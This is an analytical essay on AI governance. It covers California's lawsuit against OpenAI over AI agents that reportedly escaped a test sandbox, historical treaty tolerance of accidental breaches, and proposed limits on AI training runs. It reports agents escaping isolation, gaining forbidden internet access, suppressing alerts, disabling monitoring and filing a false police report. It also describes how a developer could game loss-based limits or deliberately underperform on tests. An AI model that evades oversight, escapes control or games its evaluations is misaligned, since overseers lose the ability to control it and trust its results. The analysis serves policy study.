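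If the safeguards were mandatory, OpenAI could not easily argue that it had them. It had been monitoring internal use for five months, and said the records suggested that the model had a low tendency towards misalignment. But it checked the model's work only after the fact, and acknowledged that this did not prevent harm in the way its own procedures would require for internal use.

The Midas Project's legal case has a weakness apart from the disputed wording of the Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI complies with SB 53 through a separate document, its Frontier Governance Framework. If it already did so in February, California would have to show that this second document contained the same promise, or that OpenAI had made misleading statements about what it was doing. OpenAI's published replies discussed the meaning of the Preparedness Framework and did not raise this point.

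OpenAI's candor counts against calling this defection. A company trying to hide a breach would be unlikely to publish a note that drew attention to it and to the limits of its monitoring and tests. But OpenAI knew about the critics' reading of the framework when it released the model, and it chose the reading that allowed the release. If it privately thought the critics were right, it defected despite its openness. Drafts and emails from 2025, when OpenAI wrote the framework, could show what it meant.

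On the public evidence, negligence is the more convincing charge. OpenAI had listed long-range autonomy as a research area in its April 2025 framework and had expected for months that a model would soon reach High in hacking. It had time to build a proper autonomy test and to correct the wording. Correcting the wording would have taken almost no effort, so on that point Hand's test can be applied without a precise estimate of the risk.

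California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation at the time. After the Hugging Face incident in July, the Midas Project's founder told Nolan that the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI could not answer that with its February argument, because the models had reportedly worked independently for days.

### California's suit against OpenAI

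California's Department of Justice opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company and the nonprofit foundation that shares its name.

The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It claims that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, and deliberately left out protections that its public models have. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and put growth ahead of safety.

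The state makes these allegations on "information and belief" and has yet to prove them. They describe several degrees of fault, sometimes in the same sentence.

| What California alleges | Grade of fault, if proved | What OpenAI says or could argue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI used a test environment that its models could escape | Negligence | The models exploited a flaw that nobody knew about |
| It "ignored or missed" signs of escape in the preceding weeks | Negligence if staff missed them, willful blindness if they avoided following them up | Its leaders did not understand how significant the signs were |
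| It misled the public about its monitoring and isolation | Negligence if it believed its statements, defection if it knew they were false | It has been transparent and has published detailed reports |
| It obstructed the state's investigation | Defection if it was hiding broken commitments | It has engaged constructively with the attorney general |

The evidence is strongest for negligence. One of OpenAI's teams saw an agent with forbidden internet access in late May, about seven weeks before the company worked out what its models were doing. In an August letter on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), a group of state attorneys general wrote that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its isolated test environment was in fact isolated.

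OpenAI's best defense on this point is that one of the flaws its models used was previously unknown, so an ordinary security check might not have found it. But a developer can protect against unknown flaws by keeping its test computers physically disconnected from the internet. The question under Hand's test is whether that level of isolation was worth its cost before July. OpenAI has since moved its frontier training offline, which shows that such isolation was possible. California law generally doesn't allow later improvements like this as proof of negligence, partly because companies would otherwise hesitate to make repairs that a court might use against them.

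Removing a model's refusals for a test isn't negligent in itself, but it makes the tester rely more on the other protections. The tester therefore has more reason to check that the test is isolated and to watch it closely.

A charge of willful blindness would require evidence that someone at OpenAI suspected the escape and chose not to investigate. The signs from May and early July could support that charge if internal messages show that managers understood them, but according to OpenAI, the managers did not.

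The dispute about candor may depend on how people count incidents. OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). This is the easiest allegation of concealment to check. OpenAI could reasonably have left the other incidents out of its public reports if they were brief and harmless, but omitting attacks on outsiders would be much harder to defend. A list with the date, duration and consequences of each incident would largely settle the matter, but California alleges that OpenAI has refused to provide detailed information about all of them.

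OpenAI had started to publish more before the suit. In September, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary process for disclosing misaligned behavior and included six reports from the previous six months. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri cited the framework in responding to the suit. He also said California appeared to be singling OpenAI out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

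That complaint has some support. Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, have brought a separate case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports that several companies were investigating at first dozens and eventually thousands of possible losses of control. Its examples include the false report an Anthropic model submitted to the Philadelphia police.

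But carelessness throughout an industry doesn't excuse each company in it. Learned Hand also made this point in *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. Most tug owners didn't supply the radios that would have warned the crews, and Hand ruled that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The other companies' incidents are a reason to investigate those companies too. The incidents might also help OpenAI show that the problem was hard to solve, but they would make it harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen it.

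A victory for California wouldn't necessarily establish which grade of fault applies. The state is suing under its public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, and courts generally don't require proof of intent under the Unfair Competition Law. A judge could find that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people without deciding whether the company knew they were false.

The state wants court orders that would change OpenAI's practices, repayment of money OpenAI improperly obtained, and any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would together owe $400,000, a fifth of the price of the test in the earlier example. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misled customer as a violation, as California courts have sometimes done in consumer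 cases. The court orders would probably matter more to OpenAI than fines for 80 incidents.

The suit could also affect what other developers record and reveal. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's own October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. A developer that sees its rival's disclosures quoted in a lawsuit may publish less. California could reduce that risk by seeking lower penalties for incidents OpenAI found and disclosed on its own, and higher ones for any it knowingly concealed.

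## How arms-control treaties have handled unintended breaches

In the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in advance to excuse a small number of accidental treaty breaches. They did this because countries that sign arms-control treaties can't subpoena each other's records to find out whether a breach was deliberate, as California can with OpenAI.

### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

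The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield (explosive energy) above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Edward Ifft, deputy head of the US delegation that negotiated the treaty, recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that even the testers couldn't predict or measure yields precisely. A country could therefore plan a legal test and exceed the limit by accident.

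In the spring of 1974, according to the Federation of American Scientists' history *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet side suggested an understanding with the United States about "mistakes". The two countries eventually agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as violations. Such breaches would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations about them. The United States added that it would review each breach to make sure it wasn't part of a general attempt to exceed the limit.

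The understanding was at first only oral, and some US officials disliked it. In *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, Iklé (1976), the director of the US arms control agency, called it "too loose" and warned that it could make compliance hard to monitor. He wanted tighter criteria and a formal Soviet commitment to them. In *Threshold Test Ban Treaty Oral Understanding*, Scowcroft, President Ford's national security adviser, kept the wording and told the US ambassador in Moscow not to commit to any permissible size of breach.

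It made sense to leave "slight" undefined, because if it had meant anything up to 165 kilotons, a country could have planned its tests for 160. But without a number, the two sides had no agreed way to decide whether a particular breach was excusable.

Scowcroft also confirmed that the United States would test devices designed for yields up to the full 150 kilotons. Suppose a country carries out ten tests a year designed for exactly 150 kilotons, and the actual yields vary around the design with a standard deviation of 10%. On average, five tests a year would exceed the limit. To bring the average down to two, the country would have to design for about 138 kilotons, and it would still have more than two breaches in about one year out of three. The tolerance worked only if both countries also left a safety buffer. The US policy did not require one, though it called for recommendations from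 officials on making excessive yields less likely.

### One magnitude, two yields

The understanding covered a device that exploded more strongly than its designers expected, but not errors in the other country's measurements, which caused most of the trouble.

The United States estimated Soviet yields from seismic waves recorded thousands of kilometers away. Seismologists convert the strength of these waves into a magnitude, and then convert the magnitude into a yield with a formula based on explosions of known size. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give one formula for the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and another for the US site in Nevada:

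Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀ Y

Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀ Y

Here m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. A Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons has a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176, or 6.08. An analyst who put 6.08 into the Nevada formula would get log₁₀ Y = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.67, or a yield of about 467 kilotons. A legal test would appear to be more than three times the limit. A Soviet test would appear to reach 150 kilotons under the Nevada formula when its real yield was only about 44.

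The difference comes from the rock under the two test sites. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), an Office of Technology Assessment report for the US Congress, explains that the rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the seismic energy. The rock under the Soviet site is old, cold and solid, and transmits the waves strongly.

Analysts can correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from the Soviet magnitudes before using the Nevada formula. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) reports that studies had demonstrated the effect by the early 1970s, but that the US government accepted it only in 1977 and then chose too small a correction. Soviet tests later reached a magnitude of about 6.2. The table shows the yield that magnitude implies under the paper's version of the Nevada formula, log₁₀ Y = 1.25m − 4.95.

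| Correction subtracted from a magnitude of 6.2 | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 631 kilotons |
| 0.2, the US government's choice in 1977 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35, the best fit for the other main Soviet test site, Novaya Zemlya | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45, the best fit for Semipalatinsk | 173 kilotons |

The official correction made the largest Soviet tests appear to be more than twice the legal limit of 150 kilotons, but the correction that best fitted the site put them close enough to the limit for measurement error to explain the remaining excess.

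### The accusations

Estimates of a single explosion's yield could differ widely. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* put the Soviet test of September 14, 1980, at 320 to 640 kilotons and called it a violation of the treaty. The British government told the House of Lords that the yield was "probably about 150 kilotons" (Hansard, 1981).

The two governments did raise doubtful tests with each other, as intended under the understanding. During the Carter administration, Marcum and Brement, in *Soviet Nuclear Test*, advised the White House that there was a high probability that one Soviet test had exceeded the limit. They added that other seismic data, which they didn't fully understand, pointed to a considerably smaller yield. The State Department delivered a formal diplomatic message about the test anyway. But the Soviet Union could deny a breach, and the United States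 had no measurement good enough to prove one.

The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), a paper from a conservative research group, made a cleverer argument that the Soviet Union had cheated. It compared tests at the same site, where the rock affects all the magnitudes similarly. Tests after 1978 were about twice as powerful as those of the previous two years. If the later tests were legal, the Soviet Union must have spent almost three years testing at less than half the limit, which the paper rejected as unbelievable.

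The comparison was sound, but the conclusion depended on a guess about Soviet behavior. The largest tests just after the limit took effect had a magnitude of about 5.8. With a correction of 0.45, that corresponds to only about 55 kilotons, so the Soviet Union probably stayed well below the limit at first. One possible reason, mentioned by the Office of Technology Assessment, is that the country later moved its high-yield testing from Novaya Zemlya to Kazakhstan.

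In March 1987, the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment disagreed the following year. Depending on the method used to estimate yield, about 10 of the more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have had a best estimate above the limit. The same method put about as many US tests over it.

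Random error alone would produce results like these. Suppose a country carries out 20 tests of exactly 150 kilotons, and each estimate has a 95% chance of being within a factor of two of the true yield. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated a 92% chance that at least one test would appear to be 225 kilotons or more. An observer who judged each test separately would very likely accuse a country that had never exceeded the limit.

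Random error doesn't help a cheater much, though. With the same uncertainty, a 300-kiloton test has less than a 1-in-40 chance of appearing to be 150 kilotons or below, and the chance that three such tests would all appear that low is about 1 in 64,000. A systematic error, such as the wrong correction for rock, is more dangerous because it shifts every estimate the same way. A country that knew its rival was underestimating its tests could exploit the error for years.

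For these reasons, the Office of Technology Assessment compared the limit to a speed limit. Police rarely stop a driver for doing 58.7 miles an hour in a 55 zone, the equivalent of a 160-kiloton reading. By a similar standard, an estimate would have to reach about 180 to 190 kilotons before anyone could conclude that a violation had probably occurred.

Ifft wrote decades later that nobody seemed to know whether the Soviet Union had ever exceeded 150 kilotons, by accident or on purpose. It was also unclear how often the United States had done so. The statistical evidence favors Soviet compliance, but the tolerance for mistakes did little to calm the dispute because the two countries couldn't tell a slight breach from a legal test or a large violation.

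### Measuring at the test site

As a partial remedy, the 1974 treaty required each country to give the other details of its geology and the yields of some past explosions, which would have let seismologists calibrate their formulas. But the exchange was to happen only on ratification, and the US Senate was reluctant to ratify a treaty whose limit it couldn't verify. Critics also pointed out that the Soviet Union could supply false yields. From 1976, both countries observed the limit without exchanging the data meant to make it verifiable.

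The United States and the Soviet Union resolved this deadlock by letting each other's scientists onto their test sites. The US method, CORRTEX, used an electrical cable in a hole drilled about ten meters from the hole holding the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and instruments at the surface recorded how fast the cable shortened. A larger explosion produces a faster shock wave, so scientists could estimate the yield from the speed, with an uncertainty factor of about 1.3. A reading of 150 kilotons then meant a true yield between about 115 and 195, compared with 75 to 300 under the factor of two that US officials quoted for seismic estimates.

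In August 1988, Soviet scientists measured a US nuclear explosion in Nevada, and in September a US team measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk. Ifft reports that both sides were satisfied with the results. In June 1990, the two countries agreed on new verification protocols that allowed on-site measurement of tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons and on-site inspection of those above 35. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty entered into force on December 11, 1990, more than 16 years after it was signed.

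The new system had little time to operate. The Soviet Union monitored two US tests before US testing stopped in 1992, and the United States never monitored a Soviet test under the treaty because Mikhail Gorbachev had halted Soviet testing in 1991. Still, better measurement succeeded where a promise to excuse mistakes had failed. The Office of Technology Assessment had argued that a few calibration explosions could make seismic estimates about as accurate as CORRTEX, so even a brief exchange of visits was very useful.

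### Iran's heavy water

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had no similar allowance for mistakes, but the other parties tolerated two small breaches in its first year. The deal limited Iran's stock of heavy water, which certain reactors need to run on natural uranium. Such reactors can be well suited to producing plutonium for weapons. Iran had to make available for export any heavy water beyond its needs, which the deal estimated at 130 metric tons.

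The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's stock of heavy water to 130 tons. In February 2016, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitored the deal, measured 130.9 tons. Iran shipped 20 tons abroad a week later. In November, the agency measured 130.1 tons, and Iran sent 11 tons to Oman. The excesses were 0.7% and 0.1% of the limit, and Iran had not hidden them. The IAEA's director general expressed concern about the second one, but no party treated either as a reason to abandon the deal.

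Iran kept producing heavy water when its stock was already near the limit, which made a second excess likely and was careless at best. But inspectors could weigh the stock and confirm each shipment, so the other countries didn't need to trust Iran's explanation.

In 2019, by contrast, Iran exceeded the deal's limits deliberately. The United States had left the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions. A year later, Iran announced that it would stop observing some of the limits. On July 1, 2019, the IAEA measured 205 kilograms of enriched uranium, just over the limit of 202.8. A week later, Iran was also enriching uranium beyond the permitted 3.67%. In November, its heavy water reached 131.5 tons, and this time it didn't ship out the excess.

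The first breaches of 2019 were similar in size to those of 2016. Iran's enriched uranium stock was about 1% over its limit, and its heavy water stock was only 0.6 tons above the February 2016 figure. The 2019 breaches differed because of Iran's announcements and because, by February 2020, Iran had about five times the permitted amount of enriched uranium.

Iran said the deal entitled it to respond to the US withdrawal. Britain, France and Germany rejected that argument and began the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020. Each side described its own actions as a response to the other's.

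### Why tolerance can be rational

Game theorists study this kind of feud with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. "Defect" is only the name of a move, and a player can make it by mistake.

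A player who will never meet the other again does better by defecting. If the game continues, the threat of retaliation can make cooperation worthwhile. A player using tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

Tit-for-tat handles mistakes badly. Suppose two players use it and one defects by accident. The other retaliates in the next round, and the first retaliates in the round after that. They keep taking turns getting 5 and 0, for an average of 2.5 each, when they could have had 3 by cooperating. This continues until another mistake, which is as likely to lead to constant mutual defection as to restore cooperation. If mistakes are rare but keep happening, the players average 2.25 in the long run, the same as if both had chosen their moves by tossing coins.

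"Generous" tit-for-tat solves this by forgiving some defections at random. Let q be the chance that a player forgives. A higher q ends feuds sooner, but it also makes cheating cheaper. To find the limit, consider a player who cheats once and then goes back to cooperating. Cheating brings 5 in the first round. In the second, the other player forgives with probability q, which gives the cheater 3, and otherwise retaliates, which gives 0. Two rounds of honest play would bring 3 + 3 = 6, so cheating doesn't pay as long as:

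5 + 3q ≤ 6, which means q ≤ 1/3

A player could also defect in every round, for an average payoff of 5q + 1 × (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. This is more than the honest player's 3 only if q is above one half. The limit of one third is stricter, so it determines how generous a player can be. In 1985, Per Molander worked out the general formula. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated competing strategies with errors in *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations* (1992), and a generous strategy that forgave about one third of defections eventually took over.

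| Chance of forgiving | Payoff over two rounds from cheating once (honest play gets 6) | Average number of retaliations after one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | No end until another mistake |
| 1/5 | 5.6 | 4 |
| 1/3 | 6 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 6.5 | 1 |

At a forgiveness rate of exactly one third, a cheater breaks even, so a careful player would forgive slightly less often. The limit also falls if players care less about the future, dropping to about 26% if they value the next round only 90% as much as the present one. If they value it less than two thirds as much, even certain retaliation in the next round won't deter cheating.

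Governments can consider the circumstances of a breach when deciding whether to forgive it, which is better than forgiving at random. The test-ban understanding took into account the size of a breach, how often breaches happened and whether they seemed intentional, and it provided for talks in which the other side could explain itself. But a country could exploit the allowance of one or two breaches a year by committing them deliberately.

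Evernden and Marsh thought the Soviet Union would get no technical advantage from testing at 175 kilotons instead of the permitted 150. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, lowering the payoff for cheating from 5 to 3.5 raises the largest share of defections a player can safely forgive from one third to 80%. When Iran shipped its excess heavy water abroad in 2016, it likewise gave up most of the benefit of its breach. Tolerating a small breach carries little risk when the breach brings a small advantage, or when the other side can check that the advantage is gone.

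### How an AI training run differs

Developers who agreed to limit pretraining loss would face a measurement problem much like the one in the 1970s. The same seismic magnitude meant different yields in Kazakhstan and Nevada, and the same loss means different things at companies that split text into tokens differently. Calibration could help here too if, for example, every company measured its models on the same text and reported the loss per character. But seismologists can detect a large explosion from another continent, while outsiders can't measure the loss of a secret model.

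A slight breach would also be harder to define for AI training than for nuclear tests. A 160-kiloton explosion releases about 7% more energy than a 150-kiloton one, and its effects are largely predictable. A small improvement in a model can matter much more, since slightly better accuracy per step can greatly raise its success rate on long tasks. Allowing one or two breaches a year would be generous for a company that trains only a few frontier models in that time.

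The most important difference is that a model that overshoots a limit still exists when the training run ends. A nuclear test destroys the device, although the testers keep what they learned. The developer of a model can keep using it, and anyone with access to the weights can copy them. Inspectors could weigh the heavy water that Iran sent to Oman, but they would find it very hard to confirm that a company had deleted every copy of a model.

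The model can also write code and run experiments for its successor, so one breach may give the developer an advantage in every later round. In the game, this raises the payoff from cheating. If that payoff rises to 5.5, the highest safe rate of forgiveness falls from one third to one sixth, and at 6 it falls to zero. Other developers could then safely excuse an honest mistake only if the developer that made it gave up using the model.

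## Proposed limits on AI training and how they would treat an overshoot

AI developers have not yet agreed on a common limit for training runs. In late 2026, people at OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, published ideas for one, usually calling it "pacing". A scheme from 2023 and a draft treaty from 2025 partly overlap with these ideas. How often an honest developer would break each proposed rule by accident depends largely on what the rule limits.

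### What each proposal would limit

Pachocki proposes a series of "common limits" on pretraining loss and other measurements. Before crossing the first, developers would have to reach a concrete milestone, such as developing a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. Pachocki also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the next range of loss, and how to challenge their safety cases, by the time anyone first uses one.

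The paragraph proposing the limits, which Davidmanheim quotes, doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that accidentally crossed a limit. OpenAI staff answered early criticism by saying they weren't making a specific proposal, so the gaps may be deliberate. In September, Pachocki had argued that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but that enforcing formal safety standards would take international coordination.

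Kaplan replied on December 4 that basing a limit on loss has three drawbacks, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarizes. First, loss doesn't measure what RL adds, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Second, companies could very easily make a model's loss look worse. Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more RL, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has thousands of RL training environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

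Kaplan would therefore track three things besides loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent testers and evaluators inside the companies would check these measurements, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several organizations the same kind of access that the company's own risk teams have.

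Adding measures would catch a larger number of dangerous models, but it would also create more ways to cross a limit by accident. If a run intended to comply had an independent 5% chance of crossing each of four limits, it would have about a 19% chance of crossing at least one. An agreement would have to specify whether crossing one limit was enough for a breach.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, considered a simple version of Pachocki's idea, under which nobody trains a model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They thought it would help to have a reasonable third party as judge, which Pachocki does not name. But they found it plausible that later training could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build even smarter systems despite the limit.

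Their other main worry is "overhang". Under a limit on loss, researchers can keep discovering better training methods without using them. If the limit ends, companies can apply all those methods at once and make up much of the lost time. A company that breaks the limit, or a thief who steals the methods, can do the same.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of a company's computing that goes into making AI more capable. In their illustration, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and more than half of the company's computing serves customers. Companies would log every workload, classify it as capabilities work or other work, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify the totals. Each disclosure would list possible mistakes, discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and an estimated error rate, so the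 proposal allows for honest error. Misreporting would be punished, at first by including the disclosures in a company's framework under California's SB 53.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) starts from tests for dangerous abilities. When a model fails such a test, its developer pauses certain work and the other developers hear about it and pause related work too. They resume only after putting adequate safety measures in place. The paper offers four versions:

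- Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers sign a contract that obliges them to pause.
- Developers hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails its tests.
- The law requires developers to pause.

This scheme is designed for unintended crossings. The pause starts when a developer discovers a dangerous ability, and the developer breaks the rule only if it continues anyway. Reporting the discovery doesn't put the developer behind, because its rivals have to stop too. But those rivals lose time because of a discovery they didn't make. If six developers each found one dangerous model a year, and each discovery led to a separate one-month pause, all six would spend half the year waiting and would have good reason to dispute one another's test results.

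*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU AI Act's threshold, and further training of an existing model above 10^23. A technical body would track AI chips and verify how their owners use them. The cap is set in operations, so a developer's intentions don't affect whether a run exceeds it.

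### Whether a limit on loss can be fair

Any limit on loss needs a common scale. Suppose two companies' models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. One company splits the passage into 250 tokens and reports a loss of 0.80 per token. The other splits it into 320 and reports 0.625. If the limit forbids a loss below 0.70 per token, only the second company would be in breach, although the models are equally good. Dividing by characters gives both a loss of 0.20 per character.

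Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared dataset for the test. The third party would have to keep the text secret, because a model that has seen the text in training predicts it better. A leak could therefore make an honest developer appear to have crossed the limit even though its model had not become more capable.

A dishonest developer, by contrast, wants its loss to look high. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Such a model could still be extremely capable, but the first Z in the test text would make its loss infinite, because it gives Z a probability of zero and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite.

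Auditors would notice an infinite loss, but a developer could cheat by inflating the loss only slightly. For example, it could train its model to give a probability of only two in a billion to a rare token that makes up one in every thousand tokens of the test. Each appearance of the token would add about 20 to the total loss, which raises the average by 20/1,000, or 0.02. A model with a true loss of 0.69 would then score about 0.71 and pass a test that requires a loss of at least 0.70.

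An auditor could find this trick by looking at the loss for each token. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors also read the training code and data, and train the model further to bring out any abilities the company deliberately hid. They admit some cases would be unclear, such as when a company starts training its models to predict several tokens at once. Kaplan suggests that scrutiny by regulators might discourage gaming, according to The Rupture Brief.

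Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thought it must be easy to raise a model's loss while barely harming the abilities a company cares about. Davidmanheim replied that most other plausible measures would be easier to game, though a company could trivially sabotage its score on a known dataset. The reply is partly convincing, because a company can also do badly on a hacking test on purpose, and the results would give an auditor less to examine than a list of probabilities for every token.

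### How plausible an innocent overshoot is

Developers choose how much computing to use, so they should almost never exceed a compute cap by accident. Training a model with 50 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^23 operations, which is 10% below the draft treaty's cap. If a hardware fault forced the developer to repeat 12% of the run, the total would rise to about 1.01 × 10^24. That would breach the cap only if repeated work counts toward it. Either way, the developer would know the new total before restarting the run.

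Accidental overshoots are more likely when the limit applies to a share of a company's computing, because someone has to decide what each workload is for. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up AI. This makes cheating harder, but a company could exceed its share because an auditor reclassified a safety project. Dean and Larsen believe that strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the company's total computing, a company that used 20% for capabilities might appear to use between 14% and 26%.

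Loss is harder to control than compute, but a developer can try to avoid an accidental overshoot by forecasting the final loss from smaller models, as OpenAI did accurately for GPT-4, and by measuring the loss during the run and stopping early. The remaining risk comes mostly from the difference between the developer's own measurement and the official one. If the official test had a standard error of 0.003, a model with a true loss of 0.703 would have a 16% chance of scoring below 0.700. Stopping at 0.706 instead would reduce that chance to about 2%.

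Developers usually make smaller adjustments to the model towards the end of pretraining, which often makes the loss fall faster. A team that checked only every few days could therefore miss the moment its model crossed the limit.

Tested ability is the hardest to predict, and better elicitation could raise it past a limit even after training has ended. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. If a limit were set on the speed of AI research, one of Kaplan's measures, a company might cross it without any single training run being responsible.

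These differences affect how suspicious a crossing should look. Suppose that in one run out of twenty, the developer deliberately breaks the limit. In the other nineteen, the developer intends to comply but may cross it by accident, with the chances shown in the table. These chances are illustrative, but their order follows from how much control developers have over each measure.

| What the agreement limits | Chance that an honest run crosses the limit | Chance that a given crossing was deliberate |
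|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 0.1% | 98% |
| Pretraining loss | 2% | 72% |
| Tested ability | 20% | 21% |

Based on these figures, other members could reasonably presume that a company that exceeded a compute cap had cheated, but they would usually be wrong to presume this about a company whose model did unexpectedly well on a hacking test.

Compute gives the clearest evidence of cheating but is the weakest measure of danger, while the reverse is true of ability tests. The draft treaty's very low compute cap and restrictions on research into better methods are meant to compensate for this weakness. They leave a wider margin for improvements in efficiency, but they would also ban training anything like today's leading models.

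An agreement that allows frontier training would work better if it treated compute and loss differently from tests of ability. It could set limits on compute and loss, with penalties for breaking them. Tests of ability could trigger duties to pause and add safeguards, as in *Coordinated Pausing*, with penalties only for ignoring those duties. Members would then have less reason to avoid the most informative tests.

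### A run that ends slightly past the limit

Suppose several companies have agreed not to train a model with a loss below 0.700 on a shared, secret text. One company files a forecast of 0.710 before its run. At the end of pretraining, the company measures a loss of 0.704, but the official test gives 0.694. At the rate OpenAI has improved since February 2026, the model is about two weeks of progress past the limit.

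The response below is a suggestion. Parts of it come from existing laws and proposals, which it names, and the rest is inference.

The member would report the crossing within 72 hours of getting the official result, the deadline New York has set for safety incidents. The report would go to whoever judges compliance and would include the forecast, the measurements during the run, and a list of everyone who has had access to the model. Other members would learn that a run had crossed the limit and by how much, but not how the company trained the model. Under *Coordinated Pausing*, developers told of a dangerous ability would also pause related work. That seems too much for an excess of 0.006 in loss with no sign yet of a dangerous ability.

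Pretraining has already finished, so RL is the important thing to stop. A limit on loss has an advantage here over a limit on tested ability, because the member discovers the overshoot before the model becomes a capable agent.

The member would then encrypt the model and split the key with an outside inspector, so that neither could open the file alone. Deleting the model instead would be hard to verify and would prevent inspectors from measuring it again. Encryption has a similar weakness, since a dishonest member could hide an unencrypted copy, but inspectors could later compare the encrypted model with a suspicious one.

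The member could continue from a copy saved during training instead of starting again. Loss falls gradually, so one of the saved copies probably scores just above 0.700 on the official test. If the last 5% of a $400 million run took place below the limit, the member would lose about $20 million of computing. It might lose somewhat more if the copy came from before the final phase of smaller adjustments, because it would have to repeat that phase and stop sooner.

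A ban on using the sealed model to build successors would need to stop the member from training another model on its answers, using it to grade answers in RL or write research code, and starting a new run from its weights. Dean and Larsen's logs could help inspectors enforce the ban, although they designed the logs to measure how companies divide their computing. For each internal use of a model, the log would identify the model and record whether its output went into training and which research jobs it started. Inspectors could search those records for the sealed model.

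If the low loss came from a new training method, no ban can make the staff forget it. Their knowledge is a small version of the overhang that worries Larsen and colleagues. The member could at least account for the method in its next forecast and plan to stop further from the limit.

Inspectors would first measure the model again on fresh secret text. If it scored 0.703, some of the original text had probably leaked into the training data, and the case might end there. If it scored 0.695, the overshoot would be real, and inspectors would then compare the forecast with the company's internal planning documents and find out when staff last checked the loss. The evaluators Anthropic plans to have inside the company would be well suited to this work, since their planned access covers internal processes, systems and data.

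The member's other projects could resume once the inspectors accepted a wider safety buffer. The sealed model would stay sealed until the members lifted the limit for everyone, which under Pachocki's proposal requires reaching the monitoring milestone. That could take a long time. Stein-Perlman objects that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, and doubts that anyone will soon.

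Lifting the limit would also give the member a head start, because it would already have a model in the newly permitted range. If its rivals needed three months to train their own, the member could have to wait that long before opening the file.

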